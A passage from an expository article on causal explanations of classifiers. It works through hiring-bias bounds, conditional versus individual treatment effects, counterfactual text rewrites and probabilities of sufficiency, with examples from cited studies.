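| Engineering | 90% | 40% | 50–60% |
| Nursing | 50% | 60% | 0–40% |
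| All | 70% | 50% | 25–50% |

The lower bound on the share of applications that pass only with a man rises from 20 to 25 percent. The overall difference is still 20 points, so at least 5 percent of applications pass only with a woman. This disproves monotonicity without anyone seeing an individual result.

Later work extends these bounds. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives formulas for attributes and outcomes with more than two values, such as star ratings. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) uses incomplete knowledge of the causal graph to tighten the bounds. Even so, the bounds may not help much in practice. Mueller (2021) writes in a thesis that they are often too loose to be informative and that the assumptions needed for an exact value are often too strong to defend.

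A woman whose application failed might ask how likely it is that she would have passed as a man. If men and women send otherwise comparable applications, the published totals imply that 50 of every 100 women fail. At least 20 of those 50, and possibly all of them, would have passed as men, so the probability for a randomly chosen woman who failed is between 40 and 100 percent.

Lawsuits over harmful exposures raise the same problem. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a *relative risk* above 2, meaning that exposed people suffer the harm more than twice as often as unexposed people. Without confounding, a ratio that high guarantees that more than half of the exposed people who suffered the harm would have avoided it without the exposure. In the hiring example the ratio is only 50/30, or 1.67. But a ratio below 2 doesn't show that gender probably made no difference, because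 the probability that it did could still be as high as 100 percent.

If men and women apply for different jobs, their applications aren't comparable, but the classifier's actual decisions can help narrow down how many of the women who failed would have passed if they were men. Suppose the classifier passed 450 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. According to the audit, 700 of these 1,000 applicants would pass if all of them were men. The actual men account for 450 of the 700, so the other 250 are women who would pass if they were men. Up to 150 of those women could have passed anyway. Therefore, between 100 and 250 of the 350 women who failed (29 to 71 percent) would have passed if they were men.

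### Averages over similar texts

Averaging the effect only over texts that share a given text's measured attributes gets closer to the effect on that text's prediction. Statisticians call the result a *conditional average treatment effect*. The S-Learner estimates this kind of effect by comparing two predictions from a regression on attribute labels.

A conditional average can be as misleading as an overall one if the analyst hasn't measured the attribute that the effect depends on. Suppose an auditor of the first hiring classifier labels education and experience but not the kind of job. If both jobs are equally common at every level of education and experience, the average effect of gender is 0 in every group, although gender changes every applicant's score by 0.3.

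Controlling for confounders doesn't solve this problem. Vegetabile (2021), in *On the Distinction Between "Conditional Average Treatment Effects" (CATE) and "Individual Treatment Effects" (ITE)*, gives an example where the effect on each person is 1 + x + z. The analyst measures x but not z, and z doesn't influence who gets the treatment, so it causes no confounding. If z averages −x among people with the same x, the two terms cancel on average and the conditional average effect is 1 at every x. But with the variances in the example, individual effects have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so about 36 percent of people have a negative effect. A larger sample would only make the estimate of the conditional average effect more precise.

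The result also depends on which attributes the analyst conditions on. In another of Vegetabile's examples, the individual effect is x₁² − x₂² + z² + 1, where the three variables are independent and each has mean 0 and variance 1. Take a person with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 2:

- Among people with the same x₁, the average effect is 5.
- Among people with the same x₂, it is −1.
- This person's own effect is 1 + z², which can't be negative.

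Two analysts could each estimate their conditional effect perfectly and disagree about whether the treatment helps this person.

The term "individualized effect" adds to the confusion. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) defines it as the expected difference in risk for someone with given measured characteristics, while acknowledging that nobody can observe a truly individual effect.

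Bynum, Perrett and colleagues (2026), in *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom*, argue that even one fixed individual has many possible effects. Their main example is a trial of a new curriculum, with schools as the individuals. The effect on a school's test scores depends on a measured property x, such as the number of teachers, and on the amount of private tutoring v, which nobody measures. Tutoring varies from one run of the trial to the next around a level u that is typical of the school. The students' luck in the tests also varies. In one of their simulations:

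effect = x − 2v + 2 × (luck with the new curriculum − luck with the old one)

Among schools with x = 1, the average effect is 1. For a school with x = 1 and u = 1, the average effect over many runs is 1 − 2 = −1. Its effects in single runs vary around −1 with a standard deviation of about 3.5, so about 39 percent of them are positive. The researchers also simulated trials using data on New York City high schools, leaving out luck. The different kinds of effect still disagreed in sign for a large share of the schools.

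### One text, many admissible rewrites

Once a counterfactual text is fixed, an analyst can compute exactly how switching to it changes a classifier's prediction, whereas nobody can teach the same students under both curricula at once. An auditor who keeps the results for each pair of texts can therefore count the applications that pass only when the applicant is a man, and doesn't need to estimate bounds on that number.

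The uncertainty lies in the choice of counterfactual text. Suppose the woman whose application failed had written "I captained the women's chess team." The classifier gave her application a score of 0.45, and the cut-off is 0.5. If she had been a man, that sentence could have read in several ways:

| Rewritten sentence | Score | Effect | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I captained the men's chess team." | 0.48 | 0.03 | fail |
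| "I captained the chess team." | 0.60 | 0.15 | pass |
| "I was captain of the university chess team." | 0.69 | 0.24 | pass |

All three are admissible because each changes the applicant's gender and keeps her achievement. So this one prediction has individual effects ranging from 0.03 to 0.24.

ICaCE handles this by averaging over the texts that the same circumstances could have produced, so even this "individual" effect is an average. If the three rewrites are equally likely, the ICaCE is 0.14.

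The average depends on how likely each rewrite is. If the applicant would have written "the men's chess team" with 80 percent probability and each of the other two sentences with 10 percent, the ICaCE falls to 0.063. Nobody can know these probabilities for a real person. The probabilities that a language model assigns to the sentences could serve as a substitute, but they describe what the model would write rather than what the applicant would.

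In practice, Abraham and colleagues replace the expectation with the classifier's output for one human edit. This gives a single row of the table (0.03, 0.15 or 0.24, depending on the editor). One edited pair isn't enough to tell how much the effect varies between rewrites, whether this edit is typical, or whether another fair edit would have changed the decision.

The simulations by Toker and colleagues avoid the problem because they reuse every source of chance, which leaves only one possible counterfactual text. A real applicant's choice of words also involves chance, but nobody has a record of it to reuse.

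Generating more rewrites helps an analyst estimate the ICaCE but doesn't narrow the range of effects. In the example, the effects have a standard deviation of about 0.09, so an average over 100 independent rewrites would have a standard error of about 0.009. Individual rewrites would still give effects from 0.03 to 0.24, so an explanation of this prediction should report the range as well as the average. The explanation should leave out any rewrite that also adds a degree or drops the captaincy, because the variation they add is error.

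### The probability of sufficiency

Two of the three rewrites pass, so if all three are equally likely, the probability that being a man would have been enough to change this decision is 2/3. This is a *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that changing an attribute would change the outcome, given the outcome that actually occurred. Tian and Pearl studied how to bound it from population data. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) calculates it for single predictions.

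Their method combines the classifier with a causal model of the attributes and a generator that produces an input with any chosen attribute values. They tested it on photographs of celebrities' faces rather than on texts. In one example, a classifier correctly labels a woman as young, and they ask whether it would label her as old if she were old:

1. Set "young" to false in the causal model.
2. Calculate the probability of each combination of gray hair and glasses, which depend on age, given what the photograph shows.
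3. Generate an image for each combination and run the classifier on it.
4. Add up the probabilities of the combinations that the classifier labels as old.

If the woman were older, the classifier would label her as old with gray hair, glasses or both, but as young with neither. The probability that making her older changes her label to old, called the probability of sufficiency, is 0.121. The average among all the young people whom the classifier labels as young is 0.972. Someone who knew only that average would expect her label to change too, but there is an 88 percent probability that it doesn't. If her hair and glasses stay as they are, which corresponds to the direct effect, the probability of sufficiency is 0.

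The average effect of gray hair depends heavily on the group. Making the hair gray is enough to change the label from young to old for 32 percent of people overall, 58 percent of men and 18 percent of women. Among men with glasses the share is 81 percent, although that group has only 43 photographs. Each percentage is an average over photographs, and for each photograph the generated gray-haired version either changes the label or doesn't.

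Data and a causal graph don't fully determine the equations needed in step 2, so Bjøru and colleagues also calculate the range over all equations that fit both. For the woman's photograph, it is 0.121 to 0.138. This narrow range doesn't account for errors in the generator or in the graph, where a language model chose the direction of the arrows. The generator distinguishes only two ages, so adding glasses to someone who is almost old may also make the face younger. Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that such a shift could change the prediction and that the explanation would wrongly attribute the change to the glasses.

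The generator also produces only one image for each combination of attributes. An analyst applying the method to text would need several rewrites for each combination. Otherwise, the result would depend on the wording of a single rewrite, as in the chess example.

A probability of sufficiency depends on the cut-off as well as on the effect. With a cut-off of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts, but a much larger change from 0.05 to 0.45 does not. This measure suits an applicant who cares only about the decision, but it can hide an attribute's influence on the score. In a second classifier, which judges attractiveness, adding arched eyebrows changed the label from "not attractive" to "attractive" for only 3.4 percent of young women. The figure for women was 99.5 percent under TCAV, which measures how often a small step in the attribute's direction would raise the score. Bjøru and colleagues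 think that correlated attributes may have inflated the TCAV figure, but the two measures would differ even without them.

### When to use averages and when to use individual effects

An employer choosing between two hiring classifiers has to consider thousands of people, most of whom haven't applied yet, so average effects are the natural basis for the choice. They are also the basis for ranking attributes, because the guarantee of correct order that Gat and colleagues proved holds only for averages. Since opposite effects can cancel out in an average, the employer should calculate the averages separately for each kind of job and also look at the absolute changes.

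Averages are also much easier to estimate, because random errors largely cancel over many texts. The appendix by Abraham and colleagues includes an error measure that compares a method's average estimate with the average effect. A method whose estimates are 0.2 too high for half of the texts and 0.2 too low for the rest has an error of 0 on this measure, but an error of 0.2 when measured text by text. Such a method would be good enough for an audit, but it would give a wrong estimate to every applicant who asked about their own score.

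Abraham and colleagues built their benchmark, CEBaB, around individual effects because they think the most practical question is why a model produced its output for an actual input. They didn't test how well the methods estimate average effects, so a method's rank on CEBaB is weak evidence of how well it would serve an auditor.

Someone contesting a decision needs the individual effect. The difference of 20 percentage points in pass rates doesn't show that gender affected this applicant, who might have failed as a man too. Nor would an average effect of zero show that the classifier treated her fairly. Running the classifier on several rewrites of her application would give better evidence. Ideally, she and the employer would agree on the rewrites before seeing the scores. In the chess example, all three rewrites raise her score, which suggests that being a woman lowered it. Only some of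 them raise it enough for her to pass, so whether she would have passed as a man depends on which sentence she would have written.
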